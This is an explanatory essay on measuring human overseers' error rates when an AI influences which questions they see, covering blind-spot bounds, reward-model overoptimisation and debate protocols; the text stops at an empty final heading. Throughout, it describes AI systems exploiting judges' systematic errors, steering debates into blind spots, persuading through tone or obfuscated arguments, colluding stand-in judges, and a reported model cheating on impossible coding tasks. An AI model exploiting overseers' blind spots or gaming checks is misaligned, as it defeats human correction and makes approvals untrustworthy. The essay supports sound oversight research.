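# Measuring how often human overseers err when an adversary chooses the questions

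## Why an overseer's error rate depends on who picks the questions

People who oversee AI systems rate their answers, review their code and research, and approve or block their actions. Researchers usually estimate how often overseers make mistakes by giving them a sample of ordinary questions with known answers and counting the wrong verdicts. But an AI system can influence which questions reach its overseers, by design or as a by-product of its training, and they may then err far more often than they did on the sample.

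Suppose a reviewer checks an AI system's answers to factual questions but never opens the sources they cite. In a test on 100 answers, 90 correct and 10 wrong, the reviewer rejects one correct answer and approves four wrong ones, an error rate of 5%. Each of the four cites a source that does not support its claim. The developers then train the system on the reviewer's verdicts. Answers with arithmetic errors become rare because the reviewer rejects them, while answers with bad citations become common because the reviewer approves them. If 25 of the next 100 answers are wrong and all 25 have bad citations, the reviewer will approve all 25. The error rate will then be at least 25%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

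### How human verdicts reach an AI system

The most familiar channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic version that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes, people mark a model's outputs as good or bad under a policy that sets out what to prefer, and developers train the model to produce more of the good ones. Because people are slow and expensive, developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers also increasingly replace the raters outright with automated ones to cut cost and variability. A judge is the overseer whose verdicts researchers score, normally a person, and a machine judge is a model in that role.

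The questions change even in a well-behaved training run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that people are asked different questions as the system learns new types of action. This is necessary because a model of human preferences is accurate only where it has applicable data.

People also review finished or ongoing work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an AI agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, expects layered oversight of agents that might be working against their developers. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes one version, in which automated filters look first and a person confirms any costly step. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which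 AI agents do most AI safety research. Human researchers would then resemble a funding body assessing its grantees' work.

Debate is a proposed method for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested that two AI agents take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a choice of holiday, in which one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the passport point while knowing little about either place. In longer debates the agents keep narrowing the dispute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*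 (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debates in which the debaters choose one branch of a much larger tree of possible arguments, and the judge rules only on the final sub-problem at the end of that branch.

### What an error rate is relative to

A question here means one item that a judge rules on, including any answer or argument shown with it. Ground truth is the correct verdict, and a judge can be said to err only if we assume that one exists. For a sum, nobody disputes the correct verdict. For a question about values, Irving and Askell take it to be the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out, though they concede that this ideal has subtleties when applied to real people. UK AISI avoids this difficulty by assuming that outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know, even if it is not immediately discernible.

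The error rate is the share of verdicts that differ from ground truth. A false acceptance approves a wrong answer, and a false rejection rejects a right one. A single overall rate can hide a large difference between the two. The reviewer with 95 correct verdicts out of 100 missed four of the ten wrong answers, so a system that submitted only wrong answers, in the same mix, would get 40% of them approved without any skill in choosing them. Machine judges also tend to make more false acceptances than false rejections. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, false acceptances made up roughly 60–65% of the errors of the three best. False rejections can also help an adversary, most obviously in debate, where a dishonest debater wins if the judge rejects an honest opponent's point.

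Errors also differ in whether they recur. Random errors vary when the same judge, or a comparable one, sees the same question again, so repetition averages them out, while systematic errors recur whenever that question or a similar one comes up. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people assessed AI systems on software development tasks, and the least accurate of them erred on 23.77% of verdicts about one system. Taking a majority vote of the three reduced the overall error rate to 6.01%. But the study measured errors against the answers that the same three people reached after discussing their disagreements, so it would not have detected mistakes that all three shared, which voting cannot remove.

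Buhl and colleagues rely on this difference when they argue that random errors in human verdicts should average out over the course of training, leaving systematic error as the concern. One reader of UK AISI's research plans objected that every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. This is partly right, since even a lapse of attention late on a Friday has causes. When a judge faces an adversary, though, the important question is whether the adversary can predict the lapse well enough to exploit it.

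To say who picks the questions, two distributions are needed. The reference distribution, written μ, is the distribution of questions from which researchers draw their test sample. The induced distribution, written ν, is the one that reaches the judge once an AI influences the choice, a contrast on which Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, builds an argument about debate. If e(x) is the chance that the judge errs on question x, the two error rates are weighted averages of the same quantities:

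error rate under μ = Σ μ(x) · e(x)

error rate under ν = Σ ν(x) · e(x)

The adversary changes only the weights and leaves the judge's weaknesses, which are all in e(x), unchanged. In the citation example, wrong answers with a bad source had a weight of 4% under μ and 25% under ν, and the reviewer's chance of error on them was 1 in both cases. The error rate can also depend on the weights when there is no adversary. Irving and Askell cite a study of several commercial gender classifiers, which had error rates of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women. Anyone who tested such a classifier mainly on photographs of white men would have correctly reported an error rate close to 1% for that sample.

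### How researchers estimate the ordinary rate

Researchers usually start with a benign sample, meaning questions drawn without regard to where the judge is weak. They establish the ground truth for each question, withhold it from the judge, collect the verdicts and divide the number of wrong verdicts by the total. They then add a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which questions were drawn. For 5 errors in 100 verdicts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. For 50 errors in 1,000, it runs from about 4% to 6.5%. The reviewer's false-acceptance rate is much less certain because it is based on only ten wrong answers. The reviewer missed four of them, which gives an interval of about 17% to 69%.

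The interval accounts only for sampling error. A thousand more questions from μ would tighten the estimate of the error rate under μ, but they would help estimate the rate under ν only to the extent that they exposed more of the judge's weak spots.

Measuring an overseer's error rate requires ground truth, which is expensive to produce. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces a collection of worked solutions with annotated errors, notes that accurately labelling errors in long-form reasoning takes a lot of time and money. Researchers therefore look for questions whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that an expert can check but the non-expert judge cannot, and completed research problems whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. Buhl and colleagues propose checking human verdicts against ground truth in fields like mathematics, but warn that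 the result may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer. UK AISI's alignment team raised a similar doubt in its May 2025 research agenda, which says that oversight methods may do unusually well on tasks that people can oversee easily, hiding how those methods fail. The benign sample is therefore already skewed towards questions with checkable answers before any AI has influenced it.

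### Three ways an AI can change what the judge sees

An AI can affect which output it submits, because most open-ended tasks have many acceptable solutions and even more that only look acceptable. UK AISI's alignment team notes that a model could therefore pick a valid solution that creates a weakness for later use. Likewise, in the citation example, the reviewer chose the topics, but the system's training determined which kinds of wrong answer the reviewer saw.

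An adversary can influence which sub-question the judge has to decide. In debate this is part of the method, since the debaters choose where to take the argument. It also happens in ordinary review, whenever an agent summarises a long piece of work and flags two or three decisions for a person to approve. A judge who is reliable on nearly every step of an argument gives little protection if the dispute always ends up on one of the few steps where the judge is unreliable.

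The third route is presentation. Irving and Askell expect different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, so people may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" better or worse than the same question with an argument attached. UK AISI notes that people judge experts' trustworthiness partly by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, all of which a model can learn to produce. It also notes that in earlier human debate experiments, malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A question includes whatever is displayed beside it, so changing the presentation creates a new question and shifts ν, just as the choice of output does.

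A high volume of cases can make the judge worse at the same questions, so that e(x) itself rises. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to come under pressure to get through large quantities of AI-generated work quickly. UK AISI worries about auditors whose cases are almost all harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one. A test of a fresh judge on 100 questions would not detect this rise.

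### Training can do this without intent

None of these routes requires a system that wants to deceive anyone. Judge hacking, in which an AI gains approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right, can arise from ordinary training. Irving and Askell explain that a system that learns from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. Training then reinforces whatever people approve, including their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues make this central to their case against relying on automated safety research. Training removes the kinds of error that human reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They explicitly exclude scheming agents from this argument, and they address only the direction of the pressure, not how large the resulting error rate would be.

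The effect of a system with aims of its own would be harder to measure than that of training pressure. Training pressure works through verdicts that the judge has already given, so researchers can check a sample of them. A strategic system could behave well for as long as it expected such checks. UK AISI's alignment team points out that typical guarantees from learning theory cover all but a small fraction ε of cases and treat the failures as randomly scattered, whereas in the worst case for safety an advanced AI controls where they occur. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume, to be cautious, that every remaining error leads to the worst available outcome.

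### Systematic human error as a research problem

UK AISI's research agenda covers this problem under the heading "systematic human error". It considers an AI model trained on the verdicts of human raters who know less about the task than the model does, though weaker AI assistants may help them. The institute lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of error, and asks how to design the training process so that the model turns out good anyway. Many of its suggested projects would improve judgments in general, for example by weighting verdicts by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them confer or giving them more time. Such measures could lower the benign error rate considerably while leaving blind spots that all the raters share, which an adversary could still exploit.

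The alignment team's agenda includes a version of the problem that addresses that gap. People may be reliably wrong on certain topics, or there may be dependable ways to "jailbreak" them, so the task is to design a debate protocol that would stop a debater from steering questions into those areas even when nobody knows where they are.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgements enter at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, but that the cognitive and social properties of those judgements remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that cannot go beyond the judge's expertise.

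The most informative experiment would score the same judges on a random sample of questions and on questions that a capable adversary chose to make them err, with enough judges to relate the two scores. It could show how much higher the adversarial error rate is, and whether the judges who do best on ordinary questions also do best under attack. The ranking could be enough for choosing between judges, but a safety argument that depends on a maximum error rate requires the adversarial rate itself. Direct evidence on either question is scarce. Mathematical arguments can bound the gap between the two rates, given assumptions about what the adversary can do. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate how hard each question is and hence how much an adversary could gain by selecting questions. Experiments with human judges usually use weak adversaries, while training runs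 put strong optimisation pressure on machine judges. Human inspectors in other fields have faced real adversaries for decades, but the cases they missed are hard to count.

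## What a benign error rate can and cannot guarantee

Suppose two judges take the same test and both have an error rate of 1%. The distractible judge has a 1% chance of giving a wrong verdict on any question. The blind-spot judge is always wrong on a fixed set of questions that makes up 1% of the reference distribution μ, and is right on all the others. On a benign sample of 1,000 questions, each judge would make about ten errors.

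The distractible judge has the same 1% chance of error on every question, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the questions. Against the blind-spot judge, an adversary who knows the blind spot and can submit anything will submit only questions from inside it, and the error rate will be 100%.

Because the distractible judge's errors are random, a majority vote over three independent verdicts would cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The blind-spot judge's errors are systematic, so its rate would stay at 1%. However, if an AI can resubmit a rejected answer until it passes, the distractible judge has a better than even chance of approving a wrong answer within 69 attempts. A rule against resubmission removes this weakness.

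### The general bound

Most judges presumably fall somewhere between these two, and most adversaries have less than complete freedom. Write ε for the error rate under μ, so that ε = Σ μ(x) · e(x), where e(x) is the chance of error on question x. Now suppose the adversary can make no question more than K times as frequent as it is under μ. In symbols, ν(x) ≤ K · μ(x) for every x, where ν is the induced distribution. It follows that

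error rate under ν = Σ ν(x) · e(x) ≤ Σ K · μ(x) · e(x) = K · ε

The middle step replaces each weight with the largest value it could take, which cannot lower the sum because e(x) is never negative. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the full bound is min(1, Kε). This bound holds for any judge with benign error rate ε and any strategy that stays within the limit K. It gives no protection if the adversary can produce a question that never occurs under μ, because K is then infinite.

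In the citation example, training raised wrong answers with bad sources from 4% of all answers to 25%. If the mix within each type of answer stayed the same, K was only 25/4 = 6.25. With a benign error rate of 5%, the bound is then about 31%. The reviewer's actual error rate was at least 25%, so even ordinary training can bring the error rate close to the bound.

For other judges the bound is very loose. With K = 20 it allows the distractible judge an error rate of 20%, when the true figure is still 1%. The adversary has a total weight of 1 to distribute, with a cap of K · μ(x) on each question. The exact worst case occurs when it fills the question with the highest e(x) to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the weight runs out. The questions it uses together make up 1/K of μ, so the worst-case error rate is the mean of e(x) over the hardest 1/K of questions.

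*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the same result to calculate how badly a prediction model could do on any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. Within such a group, each case is at most 1/α times as frequent as in the full data, so α corresponds to 1/K. The worst possible average loss is the mean loss over the hardest share α of cases, which is called conditional value-at-risk in finance.

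For four judges who all have a benign error rate of 1%, the worst cases are as follows.

| How the judge errs | Benign rate | Worst case, K = 20 | Worst case, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every question | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% of the time on a tenth of questions | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half the time on 2% of questions | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Always on 1% of questions | 1% | 20% | 100% |

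With K = 20, the adversary can draw every question from the hardest 5%, and with K = 100, from the hardest 1%. The error rate reaches Kε whenever all of a judge's errors fall within the share of questions the adversary can use. A real judge's place in the table depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread over questions, which we cannot learn from a benign error rate.

Li and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, fixing a maximum acceptable loss and finding the smallest group for which the model stays within it. At a maximum acceptable error rate of 5%, the three judges with uneven errors all tolerate a K of up to 5, and the distractible judge tolerates any K.

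The error rate on the hardest share of cases is harder to estimate than the formula suggests, because researchers see only whether each verdict is right or wrong, not e(x) itself. A researcher who sorted 1,000 verdicts and averaged the worst ten would get an error rate of roughly 100% for both the distractible judge and the blind-spot judge. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using one part of the data to learn to predict the loss from each case's recorded attributes. In another part, they average the loss over the cases with the highest predicted loss, correcting for prediction errors.

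The result depends on which attributes somebody thought to record. In their example, the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. For the reviewer who never opens sources, breaking down errors by topic and length could miss the problem, but breaking them down by whether each source supported its claim would reveal it.

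### What a clean sample leaves unseen

So far ε has been treated as known, but researchers have to estimate it, and the best possible result is a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is π, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n except in very small samples.

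For 300 verdicts without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the benign error rate is 0.99%. A judge who is always wrong on 1% of questions would judge 300 questions without an error about 5% of the time, and 100 questions about 37% of the time. Multiplying the limit by K gives the limit on the adversarial error rate, which could still be about 20% with K = 20 and about 99% with K = 100. To guarantee an adversarial rate of at most 5% when K is 100, the benign rate has to be at most 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 questions without an error.

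Even these figures are too favorable to the judge if false acceptances are the main worry, because only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. If 30 of the 300 answers were wrong and the judge caught them all, the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate is about 9.5%. Drug regulators already expect this caution. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging evidence on drug safety, warns that the absence of a side effect in trials does not show that the drug never causes it. It recommends applying the 3/n rule to subgroups, such as age bands, as well as to the whole sample. Carter and Woolson cite an older warning that finding no missed cases in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic about a diagnostic test.

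### When one wrong verdict decides the outcome

An error rate is an average, so a low one gives little assurance when a single wrong verdict can decide the outcome. Suppose a dishonest debater can rest a false conclusion on any one of 200 questions, drawn independently from μ, and the judge rules only on the one the debater picks. The chance that all 200 fall outside a 1% blind spot is 0.99^200, or about 13%. So there is about an 87% chance that the blind-spot judge would get at least one of the questions wrong, and a debater who can recognise such a question wins.

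The distractible judge would still err only 1% of the time here, because the judge gives only one verdict on one question. If the judge must rule on all 200 questions and any mistake is fatal, the distractible judge also fails about 87% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three on every question would reduce this to about 6%.

Picking one question out of n is the same operation as best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that each output is selected, assuming finitely many possible outputs and no ties. For an output y, let F be the chance that a random output scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability F^n − G^n, which is at most n · (F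 − G). Since F − G is the original probability of y, best-of-n makes y at most n times as likely, so K is at most n.

An adversary choosing among n random questions causes errors less often than the bound Kε allows. If the overseer always errs on a fixed 1% of questions, the exact error rate is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 18% for n = 20 and 63% for n = 100. The bound, with K = n and ε = 1%, gives 20% and 100%.

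The 87% figure assumes the questions are independent. The steps of a real argument usually share a subject, and if blind spots also cluster by subject, most arguments would contain no weak question and a few would contain many. The chance that an argument contains at least one would then be lower, possibly not much above 1%. Correlation is harmful, however, when a conclusion fails only if every piece of support for it fails. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all suggest an AI system is safe. If the papers rely on the same mistaken assumption, treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence produces far too much confidence.

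### The same problem in reward learning

Theorists have reached parallel results about reward models, which are machine judges that score a model's outputs. A reward model that is accurate on the outputs used to check it is not, in general, safe to optimise against.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-n sampling for a fixed prompt. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on outputs from the original model, so those outputs correspond to μ. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with some good alternative policy (a rule for producing outputs). For bounded rewards and a large enough n, they prove an upper limit on regret with two terms. The first shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows in proportion to √(n × mean squared error), because a larger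 pool is also more likely to contain a bad output that the reward model overrates.

They also prove that the growing term can reflect actual regret. For any root-mean-square error up to a quarter, there are cases in which regret is at least of order √(n × mean squared error), up to logarithmic factors, even though the original model produces good outputs often enough that a modest n would include some. When rewards and verdicts are both either right or wrong, the mean squared error is the error rate. Ignoring constants, a 1% error rate could then allow total failure at around n = 100, where Kε also reaches 1.

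This theorem shows what can happen, and plenty of reward models will do better. But no selection method can remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method, some combination of true rewards and reward model makes regret at least ¼ · √(C × mean squared error). C measures coverage and is the average, over the good policy's outputs, of the ratio of that policy's probability of producing an output to the original model's. The result requires C to be at least 16.

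*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for training that has almost the same form as Kε. Regret is at most β/2 times a coverage factor times the variance of the judge's error on the labelled sample, where β is the strength of optimisation. The coverage factor is the largest ratio by which the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on a path between them over-represents an output relative to that sample. The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs and a sample that could include anything the original model can produce. It also assumes an idealised form of training that multiplies each output's original probability by exactly e^(β × reward) and then rescales.

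In their simplest example, the original model produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, and the judge scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. The judge looks accurate on ordinary samples because its mean squared error there is proportional to ε. But training multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ), so if ε is 1%, bad outputs become the majority once βγ passes 4.6. In a calculation with a real language model and a judge that favoured agreement with the user, this kind of optimisation raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%.

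Labelling more outputs drawn from μ improves the judge slowly. Suppose the bad outputs are of m equally common kinds and each label corrects the judge only on the output labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that sampling from μ then needs on the order of (m/ε) · log m labels to make the judge safe to optimise against, while the best choice of sample needs on the order of m · log m. For a 1% blind spot (ε = 0.01), sampling from μ therefore needs on the order of a hundred times as many labels. A researcher who finds and fixes one error in the benign sample may still have most of the others to find.

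### How approval selects for missed mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI-written safety research, arguing that training on human approval leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument concerns what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a much more capable one. Further human review offers little protection if the later reviewers share the weaknesses of those who supplied the feedback.

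The false-acceptance rate can rise even when reviewers approve no more flawed outputs than before. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 research outputs are flawed, and that reviewers always catch the flaws in 90 of them and always miss the flaws in the other 10. The false-acceptance rate is 10%. Training then corrects 81 of the 90 outputs with visible flaws and none of those with hidden flaws. Reviewers approve 10 of the 19 flawed outputs that remain, so the rate rises to 53%. The number of flawed outputs approved is still 10, and the research as a whole has improved because fewer outputs are flawed.

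The number of flawed outputs that reviewers approve will rise only if training creates hidden flaws as well as removing visible ones. If 30 of those 81 outputs had become persuasive and wrong instead of correct, reviewers would approve 40 flawed outputs in every 1,000. Training seems most likely to create hidden flaws where doing the work properly is much harder than making it look right, since both earn the same approval.

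Bowkis and colleagues expect pressure in this direction and suggest that flaws could become harder to spot over time. They are more tentative about the total number of errors, writing only that reviewed AI research could end up with more than equivalent human research. The evidence they cite is mostly about errors that somebody caught. For instance, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This shows that training can leave serious faults behind, but not what share of faults escapes review.

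### Limits on the adversary

All of this assumes a very powerful adversary. Real systems may have a small K, and they may lack information about where their judges are weak.

Some kinds of optimisation cap K. Best-of-n sampling caps it at n, as shown above. Under the idealised training rule of Dandapanthula and colleagues, K is at most e^(βR), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 4, the cap is about 55.

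A low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point, is a much weaker safeguard. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability over the trained model's outputs, so a huge change that affects few outputs adds little to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence as α · log(α/q) when an output's probability rises to α from a much smaller q. If a one-in-a-billion output comes to appear 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), although K is ten million. The average error rate would rise by no more than about one percentage point, which may be tolerable for a chatbot but intolerable where one wrong approval is a disaster. Raising a 1% blind spot to 10% of all questions produces an even smaller divergence, about 0.14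 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also provide some support for the objection. In their most alarming theorem, judged reward grows without limit while true quality stays where it began. The theorem requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are not very rare. It therefore doesn't apply when the reward is bounded, as a verdict of approve or reject is. They also searched for the text that one reward model would score highest. The text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased a chat model's KL divergence by 13.35 nats and its average reward by only about 0.03. Training with a KL penalty would therefore not have favored using it.

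The caps are also less useful than they look, because each limits K only relative to the model's own earlier outputs. If the benign sample came from human work or an older model, K relative to that sample could be far larger. Caps also multiply over successive rounds, so seven rounds of training on the better of two outputs allow a K of 128. Estimating K requires both distributions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving points out that researchers can observe the induced distribution in the behaviour of trained debaters but may not know the natural distribution of questions.

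Limited knowledge reduces the adversary's gain but may not eliminate it. Suppose an adversary submits only the 5% of questions it considers promising. If these include half of the judge's blind spot, which covers 1% of all questions, the judge errs on 10% of the submitted questions. The judge would err on 20% if a perfectly informed adversary with the same K chose the questions, and on 1% if they were chosen at random.

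How quickly an adversary could learn more about a judge's blind spot depends on whether the errors in it follow a pattern. By the arithmetic behind the 3/n rule, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of including at least one from a blind spot covering 1% of questions, and a training run with 50,000 verdicts would include about 500. If the errors follow a pattern, such as the judge never opening the sources, a few examples may be enough to learn it. If they had no pattern, an adversary who could not reuse a question would learn nothing from them that helped predict others. Irving makes the related point that debaters with limited computing power could exploit or guard against only those sets of errors that have an efficient description. Irving's intuition is that some meaningful guarantee still holds under this limit, "but not with confidence".

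## Debate protocols that allow for errors in unknown places

We can't tell from a low benign error rate which questions a judge gets wrong. Debate is especially vulnerable to errors in unknown places because it saves human effort by asking the judge about very few points. Most proofs about debate avoid the problem by assuming a reliable judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving tries to drop that assumption by letting one debater overrule the judge on a limited share of questions.

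### Proofs that assume a reliable judge

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate a judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the problem and the transcript, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict every time. Their main technique is cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out a computation with every intermediate result. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has m simple logical steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which step Bob chose, one bit for the result Alice claimed and two for its inputs, which comes to about 23 bits for a million steps.

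The proof assumes that the judge never errs. That is reasonable when a step is a logical operation on two bits, but people may misjudge a step in an ordinary argument. Because the verdict depends on a single step, a dishonest Alice can win by putting her false step where the judge cannot see the flaw. A dishonest Bob could likewise point to a sound step that the judge would reject.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a judge who chooses at random what to read and errs up to a third of the time. But the one-third limit applies to each debate separately, so repeating the check and taking a majority vote would remove nearly all the error. A judge who was always wrong about one kind of step would not meet this limit. They leave open how their results change when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, or when the debate depends on human values.

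A second proof deals with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts and neither side can find the faulty one. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but finding a factor would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false but cannot say which.

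In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives each part a probability of being true and does not have to locate the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part until a human rules on the last one. If Alice cannot locate the flaw either, she cannot show that any of Bob's estimates is far off.

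The proof models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns one fixed answer to each question, and defines the correct answer at the last step as the oracle's answer. Systematic human error therefore cannot occur in the model. In real training, Bob's payoff at the last step would depend on how closely his estimate matched the human verdict, so a well-trained Bob would give a high probability to any false claim that the human was sure to approve. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

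It requires arguments to be stable, but stability doesn't always protect against mistaken verdicts. Under a definition that the team corrected in July 2026, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρδ chance of changing whenever each supporting answer has at most a δ chance of changing. For a chain of 20 necessary steps, ρ is 20. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are, because overturning the claim means overturning a quarter of the favorable ones. An argument that rests on a single question is very stable in this sense, with a ρ of only 1, because its conclusion changes exactly as often as that one answer. But one reliably wrong verdict on that question still defeats the argument.

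The debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues explicitly assumes that human judges have limited systematic error on the questions they are asked in debates. A model stands in for the human judge during training, so its disagreement with human judgement must be limited too. If people err on 2% of those questions and the model disagrees with them on another 3%, the training signal could be wrong on 5%.

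Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the error needs to be, and they worry that the stand-in model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They also say that debate could fail even with a perfect judge, because a debater could use a term in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere, so that every verdict is right but the conclusion is false.

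### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Irving models the human as an oracle H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, since people do not always answer the same question the same way. In principle, a very resource-intensive procedure could follow every branch of an argument and ask H a question at the end of each. Debate is meant to reach the same result by following one branch, so it shares any weakness of the full procedure. The full procedure can overcome random errors by repeating a question, but it can overcome systematic errors only by asking different questions, which Irving considers a lot to require.

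Irving therefore starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, and adds the assumption that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from μ. Nobody has to know where the errors are. In the debate, Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions, described by a function R that equals 1 for questions in the set and 0 for all others. Whenever the procedure consults the human on a question in the set, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. The set must satisfy

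Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Suppose Alice's statement is false but the human would make mistakes that support it. By assumption, these mistakes all lie in a set of measure at most ε under μ. Bob can choose that set and correct the human's answers on it, so Alice in effect faces a judge who makes no errors, and she loses. Bob needs to know where the errors are to do this, but the protocol's designers don't.

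However, Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

For example, suppose μ consists of 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice claims, correctly, that a manuscript dates from before 1400. Her first argument is that the paper bears a certain mill's watermark and that the mill closed in 1390. She needs both points, so Bob wins by overwriting one answer. Her second argument lists 21 separate features of the ink, spelling, handwriting and binding that point to an early date, and she needs only a majority of them. Bob can overwrite ten, which leaves Alice ahead by 11 to 10.

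This assumes that the judge gets all 21 features right. If the judge were wrong about ten of them and Bob overwrote ten more, Alice would lose. She would need 41 features to guarantee a majority. Human errors and Bob's changes add up, so a true statement may have to survive wrong answers on as much as 2ε of μ.

Many good arguments, especially mathematical proofs, have a single point of failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol also struggles with such delicate arguments, and they suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims and debate only the less precise ones. The same division would help here, because a computer would check the proofs and Bob can overwrite only human answers.

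A win for Bob means only that Alice failed to establish her statement, which may still be true. If Alice argues that a piece of code is safe and loses, developers can decline to run it. But if they took Bob's win as proof that the code was malicious, Bob could use his overwriting power to establish a falsehood.

### Which questions the ε-fraction refers to

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies μ. Irving considers two candidates, the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive and the induced distribution that trained debaters produce. These could differ so much that most of the induced distribution falls inside one particular ε-fraction of the natural one. If people are wrong on 1% of natural questions and 95% of debates end within that 1%, the judge will be wrong in 95% of debates, which equals the Kε bound with K = 95.

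The assumed human error rate and the limit on how many answers Bob can overwrite have to refer to the same distribution of questions. Suppose developers find that people err on 1% of natural questions, and then let Bob overwrite the judge's answers to 1% of the questions that come up in debates. If the judge is wrong on 95% of the debate questions, Bob can correct only about one in a hundred of the judge's mistakes, and a dishonest Alice will usually win.

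Using the natural distribution for both solves this, since Bob can then overwrite the whole blind spot even if every debate ends there. But he can also overwrite any other set of questions that rarely come up in ordinary life. In a debate about AI research, that set may include nearly every question the judge would face, and Alice might be unable to establish anything.

If μ is the induced distribution instead, ε is a small share of the questions that actually come up in debates. But this requires assuming that people err on at most ε of the questions that competing AI systems steer them towards. That is a bound on the adversarial error rate, which a benign sample cannot establish. The induced distribution also depends on the rule, because changing how much Bob may overwrite changes how both debaters play and therefore which questions come up.

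### Fixing the critic's choices in advance

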